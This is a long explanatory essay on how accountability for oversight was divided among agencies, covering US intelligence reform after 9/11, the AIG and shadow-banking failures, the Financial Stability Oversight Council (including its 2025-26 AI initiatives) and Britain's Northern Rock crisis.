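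The Senate Intelligence Committee's May 2010 report on the attempted bombing of Northwest Flight 253 listed fourteen points of failure. The State Department had not revoked Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's visa. The CIA had not distributed some important reports until after the attempt, and FBI analysts could not access all the relevant information. Analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had failed to connect the reports they did have, partly because they were focused on threats to Americans in Yemen.

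The committee also found that the NCTC lacked the organisation and resources to fulfil its missions, and that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats. The second finding reflects badly on the reform, because Congress had created the NCTC largely to take on that responsibility. Information sharing had improved since 2001, and analysts had access to much of the relevant intelligence. But the law had assigned the duty without ensuring that anyone at the NCTC would pursue an incomplete lead until it was resolved.

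A dispute with the CIA in the same period showed the DNI's weakness. Dennis Blair, then the DNI, sought the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each country, a role that normally belonged to the CIA's local chief. The White House sided with the CIA. Blair announced his resignation in May 2010, days after the Senate committee published its findings.

### Two objections to the reform

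Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) that the 9/11 Commission had drawn the wrong lesson. Surprise attacks often succeed because attackers choose the time and place, and because the signals that matter stand out only afterwards. Reorganising the agencies cannot remove that difficulty. Posner thought that a central director adds another layer through which information must pass, and may suppress the competing opinions that help analysts catch mistakes. He favoured a domestic intelligence agency separate from the FBI, whose agents build careers on arrests and prosecutions.

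The Commission accepted the danger of hindsight but denied that the attacks were simply unforeseeable. Since Pearl Harbor, analysts had developed methods for anticipating surprise attacks, such as imagining the enemy's options and listing signs to look for. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not applied these methods to hijacked aircraft, so the system was not set up to detect suspicious students at flight schools. The Commission argued against a separate domestic intelligence agency because it would take years to build, create another boundary during a dangerous period and lose the advantage of having intelligence and criminal powers in one organisation. The FBI already had 56 field offices and experience of collecting intelligence under legal supervision.

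The political scientist Amy Zegart made almost the opposite objection to Posner's. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she argued that the agencies failed before 9/11 because they had not adapted after the Cold War. She counted 340 recommendations for intelligence reform in official and outside studies between 1991 and 2001, and found that 268 had led to no action. She blamed habits inside the agencies, their leaders' incentives and the many opportunities for opponents in Washington to block change. She argued that the same forces shaped the 2004 Act and left the director too weak to change the agencies.

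The 2009 case partly supports each critic. A new central body missed the connection, as Posner would have predicted, and it lacked the internal organisation and outside authority that Zegart considered necessary. Defenders of the reform point to the longer record. Representative Dan Crenshaw, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, told The Center Square that "things are way better" because of the reform. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman called the absence of another attack on the scale of 9/11 a "towering achievement", according to IANS's *25 years after 9/11 attacks, lawmakers warn US security framework is ‘fraying’*. He also cautioned against treating that record as proof that the system was infallible.

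The record is hard to attribute to the DNI or the NCTC in particular, because during the same years airlines strengthened cockpit doors, the FBI moved thousands of staff to counterterrorism, and American forces attacked al-Qaeda abroad. Attacks as large as 9/11 are also so rare that their absence is weak evidence about the effect of any one reform. Some of the old problem remains. In September 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee warned that intelligence was "often present but not integrated or shared", according to JNS's *Oct. 7 reshaped US terror threat landscape, new House report says*.

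### Congressional oversight

The 9/11 Commission thought its proposals for the executive branch would fail unless Congress also reorganised itself, and called congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism dysfunctional. Leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees, which made it hard for any one committee to judge the department as a whole or take responsibility for its performance.

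Congressional oversight of the intelligence agencies had a different weakness. The House and Senate intelligence committees studied the agencies and authorised their activities, but the appropriations committees controlled the money through their defence subcommittees, where only a few members and staff reviewed the requests. An agency that disagreed with the intelligence committees could therefore seek funds from the appropriators instead. The Commission proposed either a joint intelligence committee of both houses or a single committee in each house with power over both policy and spending.

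Congress adopted neither. Each house gave one committee the lead on homeland security, but other committees kept much of their jurisdiction. In its 2026 review, the House Intelligence Committee still counted the oversight changes as incomplete, according to IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats*. Legislators had asked the agencies to give up territory but were unwilling to do the same. The Commission had foreseen this obstacle, observing that committee assignments matter to members of Congress almost as much as the maps of their districts.

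### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Commission had imagined a DNI with a staff of several hundred. By the start of Donald Trump's second term in 2025, the office had about 2,000, many of them on loan from other agencies. Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, planned to cut that to around 1,300, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. In June 2026 Trump appointed Bill Pulte, a housing official with no national security experience, as acting director and told him to shrink the office further.

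The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* cited congressional aides as saying that by July the agency had little more than half its 2025 staff. Officials said the National Counterterrorism Center had escaped significant cuts that summer. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the intelligence agencies, lost many of its senior people.

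Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the office had outgrown its original mandate. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees accepted that some cuts might be reasonable, but warned that large ones could endanger the work Congress had created the office to do. A smaller office would fit the Commission's design if it kept its authority over the agencies. Mike Casey, a former head of the office's counterintelligence branch, doubted that anyone had planned the cuts around the office's functions. "They haven't really rethought the things it does, they've just fired people," he told Lillis, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*.

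The office had lost influence as well as staff. When Pulte and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, argued in July over how much of a set of classified documents to release, Pulte backed down. Ratcliffe was already acting as the president's main intelligence adviser, a role the 2004 Act gives to the DNI. Later in July, the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, as DNI by 51 to 47. By November he was asking some of the dismissed staff to return, according to an NBC News report cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

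## Shadow banking, AIG and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Much of the lending that collapsed in 2008 took place in firms and markets that American law did not treat as banking. Financial regulators before the collapse therefore had a different problem from the agencies that missed the September 11 hijackers, which all knew that terrorism was a hazard.

A bank uses deposits that customers can withdraw at any time to make loans that last for years, so it can fail if many depositors want their money at once, even if its loans are sound. Governments reduce the risk of such runs by insuring deposits and letting banks borrow from the central bank in an emergency. In return, banks must accept inspections and limits on their borrowing. Shadow banks do similar work without these protections. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2013) defines the activity as turning short-term,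 easily withdrawn money into long-term, riskier credit without direct and explicit public backing.

Shadow banking usually involves a chain of firms. A mortgage company might lend to a home buyer and sell the loan to an investment bank, which pools it with thousands of others and sells bonds backed by the pool (securitisation). An investment vehicle buys the bonds with money borrowed for a few weeks from a money-market fund, whose customers think of their shares as cash. Together these firms do what a bank does, though none of them has to be a bank.

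In a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Pozsar and colleagues estimated the gross liabilities of American shadow banking at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with about $14 trillion for traditional banks. The shadow banking figure counts some money twice, since a bond and the short-term loan that pays for it are both liabilities, and the underlying data omit some shadow banks. The finance blog Calculated Risk (2010), in *New Paper*, quoted lower figures of about $20 trillion and $11 trillion from the study's first version. Shadow banking was larger in both versions, though these totals do not measure how much credit reached households and businesses.

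### A run in the repo market

Many shadow banks borrowed through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a borrower sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The deal works like a secured loan. The lender provides less cash than the bond is worth, to protect itself if the price falls, and traders call the difference the haircut.

Suppose a firm has $2 million of its own money and lenders want a haircut of 2 percent. The firm can hold $100 million of bonds by borrowing $98 million against them. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is 50. If lenders raise the haircut to 10 percent, the same $2 million supports only $20 million of bonds, and leverage must fall to 10. The firm must sell $80 million of bonds or find another $8 million, perhaps by the next morning. If it sells the bonds in a hurry for 2.5 percent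 less than they were worth, it loses its entire $2 million.

The sales also push down the price of similar bonds held by other firms. Lenders to those firms then raise their haircuts, which forces more sales.

The economists Gorton and Metrick argue in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo* that this happened in 2007 and 2008. They used data on hundreds of securitised bonds to trace how trouble spread from risky mortgages to markets unconnected to housing. They concluded that falling asset values and rising haircuts had left the American banking system effectively insolvent for the first time since the Great Depression. ICMA, a trade body for the international bond markets, objects that their model's calibration is fundamentally flawed. ICMA's members have a stake in the dispute, because the research prompted proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts. But independent evidence also complicates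 the account. Copeland, Martin and Walker, economists at the New York Fed, found that haircuts barely moved in a large part of the repo market where a clearing bank stands between borrower and lender. Lenders there stopped lending to the investment bank Lehman Brothers within days. Gorton and Metrick's mechanism probably describes some parts of the market better than others, but in both versions short-term funding disappeared faster than borrowers could replace it.

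The run on shadow banks began in the summer of 2007 and peaked after Lehman failed in September 2008. According to Pozsar and colleagues, it slowed only when the Federal Reserve and other government agencies replaced the private guarantees behind shadow banking with public ones.

### Regulatory arbitrage in practice

Shadow banking grew partly because of the rules for ordinary banks. *Regulating the Shadow Banking System* (Gorton and Metrick, 2010) describes legal and regulatory changes that favoured money-market funds, securitisation and repo. In the 1970s, for example, federal rules capped the interest banks could pay on deposits, so savers moved their money to money-market funds. Later, changes to bankruptcy law let repo lenders sell their collateral at once when a borrower failed, while other creditors had to wait for the court.

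Capital rules, which set how much of its own money a bank must have to absorb losses, gave banks a reason to move loans elsewhere. A bank with $1 billion of ordinary business loans generally needed $80 million of capital. It could instead put the loans in a separate vehicle that sold short-term debt, and promise to lend to the vehicle if investors stopped buying that debt. Under American rules from 2004, this promise required only about $8 million of capital. The bank still carried most of the risk, and when investors stopped buying in 2007, many banks had to take the assets back.

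Firms could also choose their regulator. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, exchanged its national bank charter for a savings bank (thrift) charter. This moved it from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). OTS depended on fees from the firms it supervised, so strict supervision risked losing firms and their fees. A later Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue.

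### Who was watching

By 2007 nearly every part of the financial system had some kind of regulator. The OCC supervised national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervised the companies that owned banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw brokers and money-market funds, mainly to protect investors. It also supervised the five largest investment banks as whole groups, but only through a voluntary programme, which it closed in September 2008. The states licensed mortgage brokers and supervised insurance companies. In 2000 Congress had largely barred the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, from regulating privately negotiated derivatives.

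None of these bodies was responsible for following a loan along the whole chain, or for asking what would happen if repo lenders and money-market funds pulled back at the same time. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which Ronald Reagan created after the 1987 stock market crash, came closest to being an overseer. It brought together the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, but had no powers of its own.

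Divided responsibility was only part of the problem. The Federal Reserve gained the power in 1994 to write rules against abusive mortgages for nearly all lenders, including nonbanks, but it issued no broad rules until July 2008. A single overseer might also have misjudged the danger. Pozsar and colleagues point out that rating agencies, risk managers, investors and regulators all underestimated how closely the prices of highly rated bonds would move together in a crisis.

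### How AIG came to need a rescue

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, with about $1 trillion of assets and businesses in more than 100 countries. In 1999 it received permission to open a small savings bank. Owning the bank made AIG a savings and loan holding company, so the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), an agency whose main experience was with home lenders, became the supervisor of the whole group.

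AIG's subsidiary AIG Financial Products traded derivatives from Connecticut and London. From the late 1990s it sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a bond or loan defaults. A swap resembles insurance, but the buyer need not own the bond or loan. In 2000 New York's insurance department concluded that such a contract was not insurance. Financial Products therefore did not have to set aside reserves as an insurer would. Most buyers also did not ask for collateral at the start, because AIG then had the highest credit rating.

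AIG had sold protection on $533 billion of debt by the end of 2007. Most of it went to European banks that wanted to reduce the capital their regulators required, another use of regulatory arbitrage. The dangerous part, nearly $80 billion, covered bundles of securities that often included subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit). Financial Products decided to stop selling this kind of protection around the end of 2005, but it kept its existing contracts.

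Many of those contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the market value of the debt fell or if AIG lost its credit rating, even if no borrower had defaulted. Gorton had advised Financial Products and built its model for estimating losses from default. In 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that AIG had not asked him to assess the risk of collateral calls, which the model did not cover.

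Goldman Sachs made the first large demand, for $1.8 billion, in July 2007. AIG disputed the bank's prices and paid $450 million in August. That month Joseph Cassano, who ran Financial Products, told investors that he could hardly imagine a scenario in which it would lose a dollar on the swaps. Other banks made demands as mortgage securities lost value, and by the end of July 2008 AIG had posted about $16.5 billion.

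On 15 September 2008 Lehman filed for bankruptcy and the three main rating agencies downgraded AIG, which entitled its counterparties to billions more in collateral. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9 percent stake. Total public commitments reached about $182 billion. The Treasury sold its last shares in 2012, and the government reported an overall gain of $22.7 billion, though taxpayers had carried a large risk.

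### Was AIG unowned?

Officials disagreed about whether any agency had been responsible for supervising Financial Products. In March 2009 Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chairman, told senators that AIG had "exploited a huge gap in the regulatory system". Two days later Scott Polakoff, the acting director of OTS, rejected the idea that Financial Products had no regulator. He said OTS had been the supervisor of the whole group and shared responsibility for what happened. He later told the House that OTS should have made the company stop selling the swaps earlier. His account is more credible because it went against his agency's interest.

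The law mostly supports Polakoff. OTS could examine AIG and its subsidiaries, and could restrict an activity that seriously endangered the savings bank. European regulators had also accepted OTS as the group's supervisor, which AIG needed for its business in the European Union. But OTS officials did not all share his view of the agency's job. A regional director told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that OTS was responsible for keeping the insured savings bank safe, not for looking for ways in which an uninsured subsidiary might harm AIG. John Reich, the agency's director until early 2009, told the FCIC that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's swap liabilities were.

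In its 2011 report, the FCIC majority concluded that OTS had failed to use its authority, lacked the skills to supervise a company as complex as AIG and did not understand that it was responsible for the whole company. The majority also blamed Congress's decision in 2000 to keep derivatives largely unregulated, which left a gap in oversight.

AIG's trouble also came from lending securities. Its life insurers lent bonds to banks and brokers in exchange for cash, which the borrowers could reclaim at short notice. Another AIG subsidiary invested most of the cash in mortgage securities, which became hard to sell. In the second half of September 2008, borrowers asked for about $24 billion back. In *AIG in Hindsight* (2015), the economists Robert McDonald and Anna Paulson describe the lending programme and the swaps as two large bets on real estate, both exposed to sudden demands for cash. They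 argue that, without help, losses on the lending programme might have made some of the life insurers insolvent. AIG's own figures also suggest that the programme mattered about as much as the swaps. In the months after the rescue, borrowers in the programme received $43.7 billion, while buyers of the swaps received $49.5 billion in collateral and payments from a vehicle the New York Fed had set up.

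State insurance departments supervised the life insurers. New York's superintendent, Eric Dinallo, told Congress that the states had already been pressing AIG to shrink the programme, and that borrowers rushed to take back their cash because of the problems at Financial Products. Without those problems, he argued, AIG could have wound the programme down in an orderly way. His argument is plausible but does not absolve the state regulators, because they had allowed insurers to fund long-term mortgage bonds with cash that borrowers could demand back within weeks.

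Under the same laws, a competent and properly funded OTS could have found both businesses, compared the cash each might need in a crisis and pressed AIG to shrink them. To that extent, an agency was responsible for AIG and failed. But OTS had no duty to protect the banks that had bought AIG's swaps, and could not have told them to seek protection elsewhere. No agency was responsible for the danger that AIG's collapse posed to the rest of the financial system.

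### The council Congress created

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The Act abolished OTS, divided OTS's work among the banking regulators, and gave the SEC and CFTC authority over swaps. It also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to address systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one firm or market spreads through the whole financial system.

The council has ten voting members: the Treasury secretary (who chairs it), the heads of eight federal financial regulators and an independent insurance expert. Another five members, including three state regulators, can only advise. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)* lists fourteen duties, among them monitoring risks, identifying gaps in regulation and helping members settle disputes over jurisdiction.

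FSOC's strongest power is to designate a non-bank financial company for Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards if it decides that the company's distress or activities could threaten financial stability. Designation needs two-thirds of the votes, which means seven members, and the Treasury secretary must be one of them and so has a veto. The council must consider eleven factors, including the company's leverage, its reliance on short-term funding and the supervision it already receives.

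For risks that do not come from one company, FSOC mostly makes recommendations. Under section 120 of the act, it can formally recommend stricter rules for an activity, and the responsible agency must adopt them or explain in writing why it will not. The council cannot overrule a refusal. Britain's equivalent, the Financial Policy Committee, has the power to direct regulators.

The Office of Financial Research collects data and does much of the council's monitoring. It is part of the Treasury, but fees on large financial firms fund it, and its director has a six-year term and considerable independence. The council's own budget is small. It approved $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). For 2017 it had sought $8.8 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

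### Four designations

FSOC designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It designated the insurer Prudential Financial that September and MetLife, then the country's largest life insurer, in December 2014. All four had lost the designation by October 2018, and the council has designated no other non-bank financial company since.

The council released GE Capital from designation in June 2016 because the company had sold more than half of its assets and greatly reduced its short-term borrowing. This is the best evidence that designation can make a company safer, although General Electric had its own business reasons for leaving finance.

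MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation. According to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), she found that the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into serious distress, had not adequately specified and quantified how that distress would threaten the financial system, and had not considered the costs of designation to MetLife. The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018.

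The requirement to estimate the likelihood of distress is hard to reconcile with the purpose of designation. Congress told the council to ask whether a company's distress could threaten financial stability, a question that takes the distress as given. AIG still had a high credit rating in mid-2007, so an official estimate of its chance of failure would probably have been tiny. If the council published a finding that a company was likely to fail, it could start a run. The judge's demand for a causal explanation is easier to defend, since designation imposes heavy costs and a company should be able to contest the reasons.

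Trump's appointees also changed the council's assessment of the two remaining companies. FSOC released AIG in September 2017, with three members dissenting, and Prudential a year later. AIG had shrunk by about half since the crisis, but Prudential had grown since its designation. The Federal Reserve never completed the special standards it had proposed for designated insurers. As a result, much of the stricter regulation that designation was supposed to bring was not in place when FSOC released the last insurer.

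### Changes of guidance

Because the act says little about procedure, FSOC explains in guidance how it will use its power to designate companies. It has rewritten the guidance after each change of party in the White House. In the 2012 version, the threshold was "significant" damage to the economy. In 2019 the council raised this to "severe" damage and promised to weigh costs and benefits and estimate the likelihood of distress. It also adopted an activities-based approach, under which it would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky activity across the industry, and consider designating a company only if that failed. In November 2023, under Joe Biden, it dropped these commitments. Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, argued that the steps required in 2019 could take six years to complete.

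A calculation with invented figures shows why cost-benefit analysis matters so much here. Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $1 trillion, and designation would cost the company $300 million a year. If designation reduces the yearly chance of collapse from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, the expected benefit is $1 billion a year, which exceeds the cost. If it reduces the chance from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent, the expected benefit is $100 million a year, and designation is not worthwhile. Giant financial companies have collapsed too rarely for historical data to distinguish these cases, so whoever has to supply the estimate will probably lose the argument.

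Trump's second administration is returning to the 2019 approach. In March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously, according to the U.S. Treasury, to propose guidance that restores most of it. The council would again designate a company only if an activities-based approach cannot, or does not, adequately address the risk, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The proposal would also give a company time to fix the problem before designation, called an "off-ramp", and let the council vote to send agencies written requests. Public comments on the proposal, FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), were due by 14 May. The council was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and the published account of the September meeting mentions votes only on the budget and earlier minutes.

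A good reason to start with activities is that if ten companies take the same risk and the council designates only one, customers may move to the other nine. But the approach works only if some regulator has authority over the activity and is willing to use it. No American regulator had much authority over credit default swaps in 2007, so the approach would not have solved AIG's main problem.

The council is also changing what it means by stability. In a letter in FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that stability depends on economic growth and economic security, and that the council should look for regulations that impose undue burdens. This aim has a basis in the act, in which Congress told FSOC to recommend ways to improve competitiveness and efficiency as well as stability. But it gives the council's small staff two jobs that can conflict, since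 a limit on borrowing may slow growth in most years and still prevent a collapse in one.

### Three criticisms of FSOC

In 2016 GAO, the congressional audit office, found that FSOC's powers did not match its mission. The council could identify a risk that spanned several agencies' fields but could not make sure that anyone dealt with it. GAO asked Congress to consider changing the law, but Congress has not given the council power to command its members.

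FSOC's defenders reply that its recommendations influence agencies because the agencies' own heads vote on them. Their best example is money-market funds. In August 2012, the SEC's chair could not get a majority of commissioners to support stricter rules for these funds. FSOC proposed a section 120 recommendation that November, which pushed the SEC to adopt new rules in 2014, but the rules left much of the hazard in place. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, investors pulled about 30 percent of the money out of one important type of fund within two weeks, and the Federal Reserve again had to provide emergency support.

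Other critics consider the council too political. The Treasury secretary serves at the president's pleasure, chairs the meetings and can block any designation, and the guidance has changed with each administration. In 2014 SEC commissioners who were not members complained that they could not attend meetings, and the council turned away a member of Congress who tried to. One justification for political control is that the Treasury secretary has to answer to Congress when public money goes into a rescue. The stronger complaint is that the policy is unpredictable. Making a large company safer takes years, and the company has little reason to start if the policy may change after the next election.

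GAO also reviewed the designation process in 2014 and found that FSOC did not track its evaluations well and sometimes gave the public too little explanation. FSOC also assessed companies mainly on the effects of their possible distress, without separately assessing whether their normal activities posed a threat. In February 2015 it agreed to notify companies earlier and publish more about its process. These changes have largely survived later disputes over guidance, which suggests that openness was easier to agree on than the threshold for intervention.

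The economic objection to designation is that it marks a company as "too big to fail". Lenders may expect the government to rescue a designated company and so offer it cheaper credit, which would reward it for being dangerous. Peter Wallison, a lawyer at the American Enterprise Institute and a dissenting member of the FCIC, made this argument for years. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish the power to designate, but the Senate did not take it up. MetLife went to court to escape the label and GE Capital sold businesses to lose it, which is evidence against a large subsidy. The companies may still have received some advantage that was worth less to them than the cost of extra supervision. Lenders can also expect a rescue without an official label, as AIG's case shows.

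By the test of ownership, FSOC has a clear duty to watch for systemic risk. It has authority to designate individual companies, but only if seven of its ten voting members, including the Treasury secretary, agree. Its resources are modest, and the agency heads who share accountability for it each have another full-time job. Camacho and Glicksman's criticism of coordination without real overlap applies here, since no member can step in when another declines to act.

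### New duties on artificial intelligence

In December 2025 FSOC formed an AI working group. Two of its three tasks promote the use of AI: helping member agencies to use it and finding regulations that impede its responsible use in finance. The third is to assess how AI investment and adoption could affect financial stability. FSOC's minutes mention possible effects on credit, labour markets, energy and supply chains. At the same meeting, Bessent encouraged member agencies to remove rules that might discourage experiments with AI. FSOC's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* brings together financial firms, technology companies and regulators, and by July 2026 the council and the Treasury had held four roundtables.

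Some senators want to give the council a specific legal duty. On 6 August 2026 Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced S. 5358, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which went to the Senate Banking Committee. PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a bill-tracking service's summary, lists a report due within 180 days on AI threats to financial stability, including market manipulation and the risks of autonomous agents. The bill would also provide for exercises with private firms to test defences against disruption, and require the SEC to write rules on how brokers and other market participants govern AI.

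Warner and Kennedy had introduced a bill with the same title in 2023. Under that version, the council would have identified gaps in its members' rules and then begun the section 120 procedure to get them closed. An agency could still have refused if it explained why. PRIA's summary suggests that the new bill also relies on existing procedures for carrying out recommendations.

A separate U.S. Senate bill from June 2026, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal's *AI Bubble Transparency Act*, would have the Office of Financial Research compel firms to provide data on how they finance AI development. The data would cover exposure to chip makers, data centres and AI developers, according to *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act* by AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds and other investment managers.

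The clearest change to regulators' authority under S. 5358 would be outside the council. The bill would let the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, examine work that outside suppliers do for those companies as if the companies had done it themselves. It would also strengthen the credit union regulator's oversight of outside AI services. Both agencies could then inspect the supplier of an AI system directly, without waiting for a recommendation from the council.

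## Northern Rock and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee

Britain entered the same financial crisis with far fewer regulators than the United States. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and investment firms, and shared responsibility for financial stability with the Treasury and the Bank of England. In September 2007 Northern Rock, a mortgage bank supervised by the FSA, suffered the first run on a British retail bank since Victorian times.

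### The tripartite system

In May 1997 the new Labour government decided to move banking supervision from the Bank of England to the FSA. That October, a memorandum of understanding divided the work among the three authorities. The memorandum, reprinted in *The Bank of England Act* (Rodgers, 1998), listed "no duplication" among its guiding principles. The authorities therefore chose not to have the kind of backup that Landau had defended.

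The Bank was responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole, while the FSA authorised and supervised individual firms. The Treasury handled the legislation and had no operational role. However, the Bank and the FSA had to inform it immediately if a rescue might be necessary, so that the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) could refuse it. Officials from all three met monthly in a Standing Committee.

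Each authority would lead on problems in its own area. A large failing bank fell in both, because the FSA supervised it and its failure threatened the whole system. The memorandum had no rule for such a case and left the authorities to decide at the time how to respond.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006) between HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) was in force in 2007. It reduced the Bank's role from responsibility for overall stability, as in the earlier version, to contributing to it. In a crisis, the Bank and the FSA would each send the Treasury a separate assessment, and the Chancellor had the final say on emergency support. The memorandum did not establish who would close a large insolvent bank or how, and it could not have created the legal powers to do so.

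The three authorities knew about this gap. From 2004 they rehearsed their response to various crises. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the exercises showed that they needed to work out how the failure of a systemically important firm should be handled "and by whom". The Treasury did not prioritise this work while the economy was doing well. It began preparing a consultation paper in early 2007, for publication that autumn.

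### From the run to nationalisation

Northern Rock had grown in ten years into Britain's fifth-largest mortgage provider, with more than £100 billion of assets. Deposits could not fund that growth, so it borrowed from other banks and investors and sold many of its mortgages through securitisation. In August 2007, losses on American mortgages led banks to cut their lending to each other. Northern Rock could no longer replace its short-term loans as they fell due, and it asked the Bank of England for help.

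The BBC reported the request at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, before the authorities had finalised the terms of the loan. They announced the loan at 7 am the next day, and queues formed outside Northern Rock's branches. Savers withdrew about £4.6 billion over the next few days.

Northern Rock's savers had good reason to queue to withdraw their money. Deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000, so a saver with £35,000 could have lost £3,300. Insolvency would also have frozen accounts for months, because British law treated a bank's depositors like the creditors of any other company.

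On Monday 17 September the Treasury announced that it would guarantee deposits. The queues disappeared, but savers withdrew another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The Treasury extended its guarantees several times, until they covered as much as £51 billion of the bank's liabilities.

Officials considered closing the bank, but its staff closed accounts by hand, and Northern Rock estimated that repaying depositors would take as long as 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in about a quarter of cases. The Treasury preferred a private buyer, but by February 2008 it had received only two detailed bids, both of which would have left taxpayers with much of the risk. The government had no power to nationalise the bank until Parliament passed an emergency law that month. The government took ownership on 22 February, five months after the run.

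During those months Northern Rock lent over £1.8 billion through "Together" mortgages, which could reach 125 percent of a home's value, although it had promised about £1 billion of this before the crisis. The Bank monitored Northern Rock as its lender and the FSA monitored it as its regulator, but the Treasury was responsible for the risk to taxpayers. The National Audit Office thought the Treasury could have sought stricter conditions on this lending, and recommended that the Treasury assess taxpayers' risks separately in future.

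### The failure of supervision

Parliament's Treasury Committee published its findings in January 2008 as *The run on the Rock*, its Fifth Report. The committee put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors for a reckless business model, but also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty to ensure that the bank did not threaten the financial system.

The FSA's internal auditors largely agreed. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held only eight of their regular "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and 9 August 2007, five of them on one day and two by telephone. The comparable average for the five largest retail banks was 43 in 2007. Until February 2007, the teams supervising Northern Rock worked mainly on insurance companies.

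FSA managers had also decided to review Northern Rock formally every three years, although the supervisory team had proposed every two years. Pollock (2008) reported in *FSA's many failings* that the department overseeing big banks had lost 20 staff in four years while its workload grew. The auditors considered Northern Rock an extreme case rather than typical of how the FSA supervised important firms.

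The FSA's board accepted the criticism but said acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome, according to the agency's statement in Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*. This claim served the FSA's interest, but it is plausible because few people expected so many funding markets to close at once. Supervisors could still have pressed the bank to hold more cash or borrow for longer periods.

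The division of labour probably made the supervisors less careful. The audit found that the FSA had assumed the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis. The Bank, in turn, was relying on the FSA to notice a firm that might need emergency cash. The Independent reported that Sir John Gieve, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told MPs that scrutinising individual banks was not his role.

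### The failure to decide

The FSA was responsible for the risk in Northern Rock's funding and handled it badly, but no authority was responsible for the orderly closure of a large bank. Better supervisors would not have filled that gap. BBC News reported that Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, told MPs the system's main flaw was the lack of any authority able to step in before a bank failed.

The Treasury came closest, because the Chancellor could authorise a rescue and answered to Parliament for it. But financial stability had been a small part of its work. Very few of its staff had the relevant skills (UK Parliament, *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock*, 2009), and the Treasury team changed leaders twice. Putting a senior official in charge of the response helped, but this only happened after the scale of the crisis was clear.

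The Treasury Committee found that the tripartite arrangements lacked a clear leadership structure and a strategy for communicating with the public. It wanted to keep the arrangements, but proposed a new deputy governor at the Bank to head financial stability and a single authority with powers over failing banks. The committee did not want the FSA to have those powers, because it thought regulation needed some "creative tension" between those who supervise a bank and those who decide that it has failed.

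Once the government offered new powers, the authorities competed for them. The Treasury proposed that the FSA alone should decide when a bank had failed, while King wanted the Bank to be able to start the process too. The Independent article *King* called the dispute a "turf war". This fits Buzbee's expectation that a crisis makes regulators more willing to act. Closing banks had been a low-priority planning exercise in 2004, but by 2008 it was a prominent job with legal powers.

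When the lender Bradford & Bingley got into trouble in September 2008, the authorities had already been watching it, and the emergency law, passed months earlier, allowed the Treasury to nationalise or transfer it. Parliament then passed permanent powers in the Banking Act 2009.

### The Financial Policy Committee

The coalition government that took office in 2010 abolished the FSA and returned banking supervision to the Bank, where the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) now carries it out. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over the FSA's work on markets and consumers. The Bank's new Financial Policy Committee (FPC) became responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole. It began work on an interim basis in 2011, and its legal powers took effect in 2013.

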